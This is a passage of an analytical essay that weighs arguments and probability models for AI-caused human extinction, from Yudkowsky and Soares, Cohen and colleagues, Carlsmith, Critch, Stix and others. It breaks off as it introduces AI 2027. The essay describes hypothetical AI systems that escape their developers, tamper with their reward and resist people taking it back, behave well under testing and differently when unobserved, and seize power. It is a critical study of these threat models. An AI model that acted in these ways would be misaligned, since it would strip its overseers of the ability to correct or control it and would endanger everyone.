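The best-known argument of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Roughly, they argue as follows:

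- Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave.
- Training a system to succeed at hard tasks gives it goals, in the sense in which a chess program has the goal of winning.
- A superintelligence grown in this way would have goals its developers didn't intend, and would have little use for people in pursuing them.
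- If it came into conflict with humanity, it would win.
- Therefore, if anyone builds one, everyone dies.

They support the claim about unintended goals mainly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, but people ended up wanting ice cream. Similarly, training that rewards helpful behaviour might produce a system with a different goal that happens to coincide with being helpful during training.

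The book's title states a strict sufficient condition, but MIRI's *The Problem* is more cautious. It says a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals, and reports that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This argument is closer to the statistical version of Hempel's model than to the strict one. The lack of such a response is also one of the conditions, like the missing sprinkler in Mackie's house fire.

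### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would kill everyone. They think that some facts are "easy calls" even when the details are hard to predict. Their introduction, quoted in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, gives two examples. We can be confident that a person with one lottery ticket won't win, even though we don't know which numbers will be drawn. We know that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though we can't calculate where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky has also often used the example of a beginner at chess, who can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win.

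This is a good way to reason, but in each example we have independent grounds for confidence about the outcome. We know roughly how many lottery tickets there are, we have often seen ice melt, and the grandmaster has a record of past games. We have no comparable evidence about a superintelligence. Confidence about the outcome in that case must therefore come from the premises about its goals and about who would win, which the chess analogy illustrates more than it supports.

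Chess also starts with equal armies. A grandmaster with only a king left can't win, however skilful, because a lone king can't give checkmate. So the analogy works only if the superintelligence starts with enough resources or can get them.

MIRI's *The problem* (2025), a later posting of the same essay, argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, so our ignorance of the specifics is no reason to think that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. That is right, but we can infer a probability from the share of possible goals that are bad only if we know something about how training selects among them. Most possible arrangements of bricks aren't houses, yet builders usually manage to build houses. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AI developers aren't like builders, because they grow their systems. This may be true, but then the argument depends on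 the premise about growing AI rather than on the share of possible goals that are bad.

Three chapters of the book tell a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developers' control and takes over the world, which may seem odd if the path doesn't matter. On the book's website, under *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a story ties their abstract arguments together, and that some people find the danger more real when they imagine one particular course of events. They chose this one because it was plausible and easy to write. In *Resources for Part II*, they add that the story isn't a prediction, and that just a few choices of detail make any particular path very unlikely.

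The authors would have liked to write ten stories, or a hundred, to show how many different paths end in ruin. One story can help a reader who doesn't see how software could cause ruin, as the ladder helped Dray's radio listeners, but only if the story's steps could really happen. Even a hundred stories wouldn't show that nearly all paths end badly if the authors picked them for their endings.

Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write an equally detailed story of how events unfold. In their experience, optimistic stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. But the dispute is about whether those assumptions are unrealistic, and they accept that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on their own story.

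### Would anyone get a second try?

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review, Kraus (2025) finds Yudkowsky and Soares's book intriguing but not a "knockdown argument". He thinks they haven't settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

Kraus points out that AI developers can pause training to check progress and make changes, whereas no engineer supervised evolution this way. Developers might also use AI systems to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that near-future systems could be useful enough to contribute and still be safe.

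He also finds parts of the story implausible. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important unsolved problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they never meant these details as predictions. But their argument does need a similar assumption, that people won't find and correct a superintelligence's bad goals in time. Developers routinely correct faulty systems, so a fault leads to extinction only if they don't get a second chance to fix it.

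The argument seems to me to depend mostly on this premise. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by arguing that methods that worked on an AI developers could test without risking everyone's lives may fail on one that could kill everyone. Kraus objects that they don't make clear why they expect such a sharp divide between the two. If AI improved gradually, each generation would help developers prepare for the next.

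However, a system's opportunities could change suddenly even if its abilities improved gradually. Suppose a bank clerk has always worked under supervision, and one evening is left alone in the vault. He is no cleverer than he was the day before, but for the first time he could get away with stealing. The manager can't find out for certain what he will do without putting him in that situation. But she has watched him work for years, and she can install a camera. So Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reason to worry that safety tests will mislead us, but they haven't shown that the tests will be nearly worthless, which the book's conclusion seems to require.

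AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes a similar argument with three premises: some superhuman systems will have goals, those goals will be bad enough to cause extinction if achieved, and the systems will probably achieve them. It notes that whether the argument works depends on quantities such as how much badly motivated AI there is, how far its goals differ from ours and how easily it could cause destruction.

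### An agent that controls its own reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne give a more explicit argument about where a bad goal might come from. They consider an agent that has to learn its goal from rewards while planning in an environment it doesn't fully know.

They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent can form at least two hypotheses. One is that the reward depends on the number on the box, and the other is that it depends on the number the camera sees. Everything the agent has observed fits both. But if the agent holds a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, it will receive the full reward, however bad the world is.

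Their assumptions, slightly simplified, are:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It isn't strongly biased towards the hypothesis its developers would prefer, and testing the hypotheses costs it little.
- If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
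- A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

From these they argue that the agent would probably take control of its reward and try to keep control. People might want to take the camera back, so the agent would have reason to stop them, and it could always use more energy to make its position a little safer. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete us for energy and leave us none for growing food. Cohen and Hutter wrote in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

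Listing the assumptions makes the argument easier to criticise. For example, the assumption about possible achievements infers a probability in favour of something from the lack of any argument against it. Betz would call something supported only in this way an unverified possibility. The assumption also fails for an AI that can take only a restricted set of actions, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out.

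Most of the debate, though, has been about whether trained systems try to get reward at all. In a 2022 essay, Alexander Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking concern agents that behave optimally, argued that reward is not the optimisation target. Reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that preceded a reward more likely, but it doesn't follow that the resulting system wants reward or even has a concept of it. A child given sweets for tidying her room might come to like a tidy room. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* put this objection to Cohen. It also asked whether the analogy with evolution shows that there is nothing to worry about, since humans don't spend their lives trying to have as many descendants as possible.

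This is the same analogy that Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that AI will be dangerous. If trained systems end up wanting something other than what their training rewarded, that supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but undermines Cohen and colleagues' mechanism. If trained systems want reward itself, the reverse is true. The two arguments describe separate routes to a catastrophe, so they are not independent confirmations that any given system would be dangerous.

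Cohen and colleagues' argument is strongest for an agent that explicitly predicts its future rewards and plans to get as much as possible. Even then, the agent's design matters, because Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had already studied when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward, and found changes to its objective that remove the reason (*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*). Cohen and colleagues discuss several other ways to avoid the problem, such as making an agent short-sighted or training it to imitate people, along with their concerns about each. Their conclusion therefore applies to one family of designs, and Cohen has asked whether researchers could build advanced agents that don't satisfy the argument's assumptions.

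### Luuk's conditions for a fast catastrophe

Both of these arguments assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would defeat us. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks this assumption into parts. He gives a set of conditions that would together be sufficient for what he calls catastrophic supremacy, and for its happening fast, where "fast" means within minutes to a couple of weeks at each stage:

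- Somebody has created a superintelligent agent.
- The agent already has the knowledge it needs, or can get it fast.
- It can turn that knowledge into control fast. Control here means the actions open to it, given its permissions, tools and access.
- The knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
- If it is able to cause a catastrophe, it does so fast.

The conclusion follows. But the last condition is a conditional whose consequent is the catastrophe, so most of what we want to know about the agent's behaviour is already in the premises. Luuk acknowledges that he assumes this condition without arguing for it.

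The formal argument also depends little on superintelligence. If an agent has the knowledge and gets the control, the catastrophe follows from the last two conditions, however intelligent the agent is. Intelligence matters only because it might help the agent to learn or gain control quickly. Luuk accepts this because he wants to show that fast catastrophes depend mainly on knowledge and control. He presents the conditions as what someone who believes in a fast catastrophe has to establish, not as a prediction. He adds that they aren't necessary for a catastrophe, which could also happen slowly or by accident.

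Luuk thinks that getting new knowledge is the weak link when it requires experiments in the physical world. To illustrate this, he models an agent that tests one idea at a time. With probability β, which represents its intelligence, it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction r of the ideas are productive. Its chance of picking a productive idea is therefore:

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

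Suppose that one idea in ten is productive. An agent with β = 0.9 then picks a productive idea 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first agent progresses about 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as productive ideas become rarer, but it never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9/0.1).

In his simulations, even an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in the physical world, compared with 9.4 when tests were fast, as on a computer. Mandatory approvals also reduced the advantage of intelligence, cutting the lead of the agent with β = 0.9 in the fast environment from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because an agent that wastes little time on bad ideas spends a larger share of its time waiting for approval.

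The limit of nine follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. In his model, a more intelligent agent chooses better ideas but can't shorten a test or design one experiment to replace ten, though a good scientist can sometimes do both. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and isn't an empirical model of real AI systems. He also accepts that his argument is weaker where an agent can test its ideas on computers, and that some people think existing knowledge is enough.

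If knowledge isn't the obstacle, the argument depends on how fast the agent could gain control. Luuk argues that even if every complex system has some flaw and a superintelligence would find it, the agent must also be in a position to exploit the flaw and must act before anyone responds. Whether it can do this, he argues, depends on the particular system. This seems right, so nobody can establish the condition by reflecting on intelligence alone.

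### From capability to power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general form of this objection. They divide intelligence into capability, which is roughly what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes their diagram of the disagreement, in which what they call the superintelligence view holds that more capable systems inevitably become more powerful, so the remaining problem is keeping control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that power follows from capability. They think institutions, incentives and regulations determine how much power a system gets.

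*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the normal technology thesis as the claim that a long causal chain lies between increases in capability and effects on society. A company may have a system that could run a power station, but somebody still has to buy it, connect it and allow it to operate the controls.

An agent can also have great power without exceptional capability. Luuk notes that rulers of ordinary ability have caused enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state. The inheritance gave them control of the budget, the officials and the means of coercion.

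Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a later step in the argument has a gap, because AI systems gaining a great deal of power wouldn't be sufficient for humans to lose theirs. A basketball coach has power over the team, but doesn't disempower the players if they have agreed to the arrangement and it helps them. Bales says "disempowerment" could mean that AI systems have illegitimate power over people, that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, or that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. He concludes that AI could disempower us in several ways, but that the most radical forms would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

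So capability isn't sufficient for power, and any argument that treats it as sufficient fails. But this doesn't show that capable AI systems will lack power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that control will remain mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). This forecast needs evidence as much as the opposite one does. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* suggests that the profit motive and competition between the United States and China will speed up adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI may not be a normal technology even if its effects arrive gradually.

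Andrew Critch argued in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, that people could hand power to AI systems without any system having to seize it. He attributes this to robust agent-agnostic processes, which would continue in much the same way whichever people, companies or AI systems carried them out. In his main example, companies automate more and more of their work, including their management, and those that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, and nobody can stop them.

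Something similar happens on a small scale at concerts. A few people near the front stand to see better, the people behind them have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing. It hardly matters who stood first, and persuading one person to sit down wouldn't change much.

If Critch is right, we could predict the outcome without knowing who would cause it, and his argument supports this better than the chess analogy does because he describes a mechanism. But a process that is robust to changes in who takes part may not be robust to changes in the rules. The audience at a concert would stay seated if the staff enforced a rule against standing. A factory owner who stops employing children may lose out to competitors, but not if a law stops all of them at once. The owners of Critch's companies have a strong reason to want such rules, since they would die with everyone else. His mechanism leads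 to catastrophe only if people fail to coordinate for long enough, and competition alone doesn't guarantee that they will fail. Coordination does fail quite often, though, especially between countries.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues also expect AI systems to gain wider access because of economic and strategic pressure. They argue that society will therefore probably enter the state of vulnerability, in which only a catalyst is needed for a loss of control.

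They argue that we could never guarantee the absence of a spark, because a system would have to work without a serious malfunction for as long as it was in use. Every deployment would add another chance of such a malfunction, so loss of control happens eventually on most of the paths they consider.

Stix and colleagues don't estimate the risk, but an invented figure shows how the reasoning works. If p is the chance of a loss of control in any year, given that none has happened yet, and p stays the same, the chance of at least one in n years is:

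1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. As n increases, the result gets as close to 100% as we like. A small yearly risk therefore becomes almost certain to be realised, provided that the state of vulnerability lasts and the yearly chance doesn't fall too far. The result is quite different if either assumption is false:

| Assumption | Chance within 50 years | Chance if we wait indefinitely |
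|---|---|---|
| 2% every year, without end | 64% | approaches 100% |
| 2% a year, but the state ends after 10 years | 18% | 18% |
| 2% a year at first, halving every 10 years | 32% | about 33% |
| Either 0% or 4% every year, each equally likely | 44% | approaches 50% |

The state might end because people withdraw the system's dangerous access or build defences that make that access insufficient for catastrophe. It might also end because something else destroys the society.

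The yearly chance of catastrophe might fall because people learn from small failures, as they have in aviation. If it falls fast enough, the total chance levels off below 100%, even though the chance in any one year is never zero. This happens exactly when the yearly chances, added up over all future years, come to a finite number. So "we can never reduce the risk to zero" doesn't imply "it will happen eventually". The yearly chance could also rise as systems become more capable and more numerous. Stix and colleagues emphasise that a system's risk changes whenever its abilities, permissions or surroundings change, which is a reason to doubt any estimate that assumes the yearly chance stays constant or falls steadily.

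The last row represents a different kind of uncertainty. Stix and colleagues distinguish a safe world, in which no catalyst ever occurs, from an unsafe one, in which one eventually does. If we don't know which world we live in, the chance for the first year may be 2%, but we can't apply 2% to every later year, because each year without a disaster makes it a little more likely that we live in the safe world. Stix and colleagues consider the safe world highly improbable because malfunctions are so hard to rule out.

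I think the argument's weak point is what counts as a malfunction. One of its examples is an odd string of characters that led early language models to explain the word "distribute" when asked about something else. Faults like this are almost bound to occur in any complicated system, but they don't cause a loss of control. Airliners fly with minor faults every day, and very few crash. For the argument to work, the malfunction that is nearly certain to happen must also be serious enough to trigger the catastrophe and must get past every safeguard.

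Stix and colleagues allow for this. They think good safeguards might keep a loss of control suspended indefinitely, though they expect that to be difficult. They cite the precautionary principle in recommending that we assume we live in the unsafe world. That may be a sensible policy, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

Their conclusion also covers more than catastrophes. They use "loss of control" for both extinction and what they call bounded loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained, perhaps with great sacrifice. We can infer little about how likely extinction is from a near certainty that one or the other will happen. If the bounded kind came first, it might even lead people to remove the access that made them vulnerable.

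## How do the conditions of a scenario combine into a probability?

Nobody has shown that all the conditions for an AI catastrophe will hold, but we can still ask how likely it is that they will. The usual method is to list the conditions, give each one a probability and multiply. For two conditions, A and B, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A holds. Suppose a town has two bridges, and each has a 10% chance of flooding this winter. If the floods were independent, the chance that both bridges flood would be 10% times 10%, or 1%. But the bridges cross the same river, so if the water rises high enough to flood one, it will probably flood the other. If the probability that the second floods given that the first does is 90%, the chance that both flood is 10% times 90%, or 9%.

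With C, A, H and F again standing for capability, access, harmful action and failure to stop the system, the rule becomes:

P(C and A and H and F) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(H | C and A) × P(F | C and A and H)

To estimate the last term, we have to imagine a world where a capable system with dangerous access is already acting harmfully, and ask how likely people in that world are to fail to stop it.

### From six premises to 5%

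In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applied this method to what he saw as the core argument for worrying about misaligned AI. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He gave each premise a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) on the assumption that the earlier premises were true.

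| By 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
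| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The probability in the fourth row is conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith thinks trillion-dollar damage is much more likely if people have strong reasons to build these systems and the dangerous ones are easier to make. He still gives a 35% chance that it won't happen, partly because he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings. In the fifth row, he points out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale is far from the end of human power.

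In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small increases in several credences can double the product, even if none of them looks like a change of mind. Raising the first five credences to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His low and high estimates for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations stood out to him. He also worried that the people he discussed the subject with most were heavily selected for being concerned about it, and that the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go".

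The six premises are together sufficient for an existential catastrophe, but they aren't necessary. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit all the premises. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking by AI.

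### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016, Yudkowsky criticised this style of reasoning as the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes someone listing several stages that an outcome requires, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. The worry is that this can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

In the standard example, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each of the last two, which implies that if Trump passed the first four, he would have at most a 25% chance of passing the rest. Prediction markets put that chance at about 75%. Arbital accepts that a low probability may have been reasonable at the outset. The likely mistake was to judge the last two stages by what people believed at the start, even though Trump would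 already have proved those beliefs wrong by passing the first four.

Yudkowsky considered this the most important of three problems. In a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he wrote that when we consider a later stage, we must assume that "every prior stage went through".

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, which can make the combined estimate too low. A commuter might divide her journey into ten steps, such as waking up, finding her keys and catching the bus, and give each a 95% chance of going well. Her chance of reaching the office would then be 0.95^10, or about 60%, so she should expect to miss two days of work a week. If she actually gets there almost every day, each step must go well far more than 95% of the time. Dividing the journey into twenty steps and giving each 95% would lower the estimate further, to about 36%.

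The remaining problem is that the outcome may have other routes. If the bus doesn't come, she can take a taxi.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, agreed with Carlsmith that the chance of catastrophe was at least 5%, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he called that number "much too low". A multiple-stage fallacy would explain how a careful person could arrive at too low a number, though Carlsmith had listed all three problems himself. He stated every premise as conditional on the earlier ones, and in an appendix he reduced the argument to three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%.

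This is only a weak check, because Carlsmith tried to make the two sets of numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The shorter argument should give at least as high a probability as the longer one, since it no longer requires strong incentives, but it gives 4.6% and the longer one gives 5.1%. Carlsmith rounds both to 5%, and the difference hardly matters for numbers this rough.

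Yudkowsky had also used as an example Kaufman's stage-by-stage estimate of the chance that cryonics (preserving people at low temperature after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In a reply reproduced in *the multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kaufman said that all his probabilities were conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier, though he hadn't made this clear enough. So we can't identify the fallacy by counting stages. The multiplication rule is correct, and a critic has to say which number is wrong and why.

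An estimate with no stages can err in the other direction, by being too high. Someone asked whether a new airport will open on time might say 70% without considering that the planning inquiry, the runway, the fire alarms and the operating licence all have to be ready. Carlsmith warns that using very few premises, or simply forecasting the conclusion, can hide how many things have to be true.

Another forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, points out that listing alternative routes can also inflate an estimate. Suppose a nervous homeowner thinks of ten independent ways his house could burn down this year. He is reluctant to give any of them less than 5%, so he puts the chance of a fire at 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The commuter made the reverse mistake when she wouldn't go above 95% for each thing that had to go right.

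### Fault trees

Carlsmith's list describes one route to catastrophe. A fault tree can combine several routes. It places the catastrophe at the top and uses AND gates for conditions that must all hold and OR gates for alternatives.

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew such a tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. It covers scenarios in which people create a "seed" AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent and gains the means to dominate the world. Near the top, six conditions must all hold:

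- Superintelligence by this route is possible.
- Somebody creates the seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Most of these conditions could be met in more than one way. For example, somebody could create the seed AI by designing a new system, by emulating a whole human brain, or in some other way, so the options sit below an OR gate. Brain emulation has an AND gate below it, because people would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital form and then run the simulation.

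A minimal cut set is one of the smallest sets of failures sufficient for the catastrophe. We find one by working down from the top of the tree, keeping every branch under each AND gate and only one under each OR gate. One such set includes all three steps of brain emulation, one way for containment to fail, and one way for the attempts at safe goals to fail. A measure that prevents brain emulation eliminates only some of the sets, but a reliable method of deterrence would eliminate all of them. That would still not prevent every AI catastrophe, because the tree covers only those that begin with a self-improving seed AI.

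Barrett and Baum didn't assign probabilities because they thought many of the values were too uncertain to quantify without a lot more research. They were also unsure of the structure in places, and marked one gate in the tree "AND/OR?". That gate covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to further training, and anything else. If any one of these would be enough for safety, the AI is unsafe only if all four fail. But safe goals may be useless if they change as the AI improves itself, and if safety requires all four measures, one failure makes the AI unsafe.

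If each of four measures has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%, while the chance that at least one fails is 93.75%. Two people could therefore agree about how likely each measure is to fail and still disagree widely about the risk, because one thinks a catastrophe requires all four to fail and the other thinks one failure is enough.

### One route, three routes and dependent conditions

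The same arithmetic shows how much the links between conditions matter. Suppose a route to catastrophe has four independent conditions, each with a probability of 50%. Its probability is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. If there are three such routes, with no conditions in common and all independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 0.0625)^3 ≈ 17.6%

This is slightly less than three times 6.25%, because simply adding the routes would count some cases more than once.

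Now suppose that the three routes share a condition, such as the existence of a capable enough system. Each route then has three further conditions of its own, which hold together with a probability of 12.5%:

0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.125)^3] ≈ 16.5%

The total risk has hardly changed, but a safeguard that removed the shared condition would eliminate all of it. Removing a condition from one of the separate routes would leave the other two open.

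Dependence between the conditions of a single route makes a bigger difference. If the first condition has a probability of 50%, and each later one has a probability of 80% given those before it, the result is:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 25.6%

One route whose conditions tend to occur together can be more likely than three independent routes combined, even if each condition has a probability of 50% on its own. For example, if the first condition holds half the time, and the second holds 80% of the time when the first does and 20% of the time when it doesn't, then the second also holds half the time. Somebody who correctly judged each of the four conditions separately could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

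### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other side and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
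- **Oversight:** we can reliably detect and disable any systems that would destroy us.

They treat these as four layers of safety, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. They use "destroyed" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or such complete dominance by AI that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying together the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

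They worked this out for several imaginary people. The table gives the probability each person assigns to each layer succeeding if it is needed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
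| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The pessimist's final figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ by only a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to dismiss the risk must be very confident in particular survival stories. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 50% must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 90% to keep the risk at 5% or below.

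They think such confidence is hard to justify. A ban would need worldwide agreement even though each country could gain by continuing, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. Their figures cover a few thousand years, so we can't compare them directly with Carlsmith's estimate, which runs to 2070.

The model also assumes that one successful layer is enough to prevent catastrophe. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh disputes this in a published comment, drawing on Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. If AI can gradually weaken society until a shock brings it down, a technical plateau doesn't end the danger, because the AI systems that already exist could do the damage. Suppose the moderate optimist accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe after a technical plateau. Multiplied by the 50% chance of a plateau, this adds 5 percentage points and raises the total from 6.25%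 to 11.25%.

Vredenburgh adds that a gradual danger may not produce the accidents that could persuade people to support a ban. Before the financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but failures didn't lead to stricter rules while banks could still borrow from each other. She suggests testing the resilience of whole social systems, as central banks now do with stress tests.

### Can we treat the layers separately?

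Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the moderate optimist's 50% for every layer isn't a neutral choice for someone who knows nothing. Our best methods of overseeing powerful AI may use AI, and these work only if that AI is aligned. If half the ways in which oversight could succeed depend on alignment, oversight has only a 25% chance of success once alignment has failed, and the probability of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third depend on alignment and another third on a ban, it rises to 10.4%.

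Cappelen and colleagues' formula already accounts for this, because it requires the probability of oversight given that the other layers have failed. But someone could easily use the wrong number, as Silver did in his forecast. In both cases, ignoring the links between conditions makes the final outcome look less likely.

Grossi objects more broadly to "linear" models, in which each barrier acts independently and an accident passes through them in order. He argues that accidents in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions, so safety is a property of the whole system. For example, an attempt to ban AI research might cut off research funding and then fail. Powerful AI could still arrive later, mostly through self-improvement, when our methods of control were out of date. He suggests that something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that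 might have produced safer reactors.

Some invented numbers show why this matters for policy. Suppose a campaign for a ban raises the chance of a cultural plateau from 50% to 60%, but lowers the chance that oversight would work after a failed ban from 50% to 30%. If the other two layers stay at 50%, the probability of destruction becomes:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 7%

The campaign has made a ban more likely and has also raised the risk slightly, from 6.25%. The multiplication still works, but we can't predict a policy's effect by changing only one of the numbers.

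### Which side has to list its conditions?

Cappelen and colleagues say their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must now explain how humanity will survive instead of merely criticising stories of destruction. Vredenburgh says this reverses the usual starting assumption, so we begin by supposing that powerful AI will destroy us and then look for ways we might be saved.

A perfectly consistent person would reach the same probability whether they listed the conditions for catastrophe or the ways to avoid it. We can turn any of Carlsmith's premises into a survival story by supposing it is false. When he rewrote his argument as a list of ways things could turn out fine, he got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which is consistent with his original estimate.

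But most people aren't so consistent, and specific claims about the distant future tend to sound speculative whichever side makes them. Suppose someone gives any such claim a 10% chance. If we ask her about four conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe, she will put its probability at 0.1^4, or 0.01%. If we ask her instead about four ways for humanity to survive, she will put the probability that all four fail and humanity is destroyed at 0.9^4, or about 66%. The same doubt leads her to the strong optimist's result or the pessimist's, depending on which question we ask.

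Omissions also affect the two estimates in opposite ways. The true risk is higher than Carlsmith's product if a catastrophe could happen without fitting his premises, and lower than the product from the survival stories if there is a way of surviving that nobody has listed. Grossi illustrates the second effect by adding a "catch-all" layer for unknown survival stories. Giving this layer a 50% chance of success halves the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the layer instead contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the estimate falls to 0.39%. He concludes that we have no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, and so probably none for the overall risk.

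That conclusion may be too strong. If the credences are right, a list of conditions for catastrophe gives a minimum for the risk and a list of survival stories gives a maximum, even if both lists are incomplete. The maximum holds only if each survival story would be enough to save us, which Vredenburgh doubts. But someone who made both lists for the same outcome and period could at least see how far apart the two figures were.

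## Can a detailed future history such as AI 2027 be judged as a prediction?

A future history is a dated, step-by-step narrative of coming events. Unlike a list of conditions with probabilities, it shows when each condition would be met and how one would lead to the next. The best-known example about AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland is a successful competitive forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

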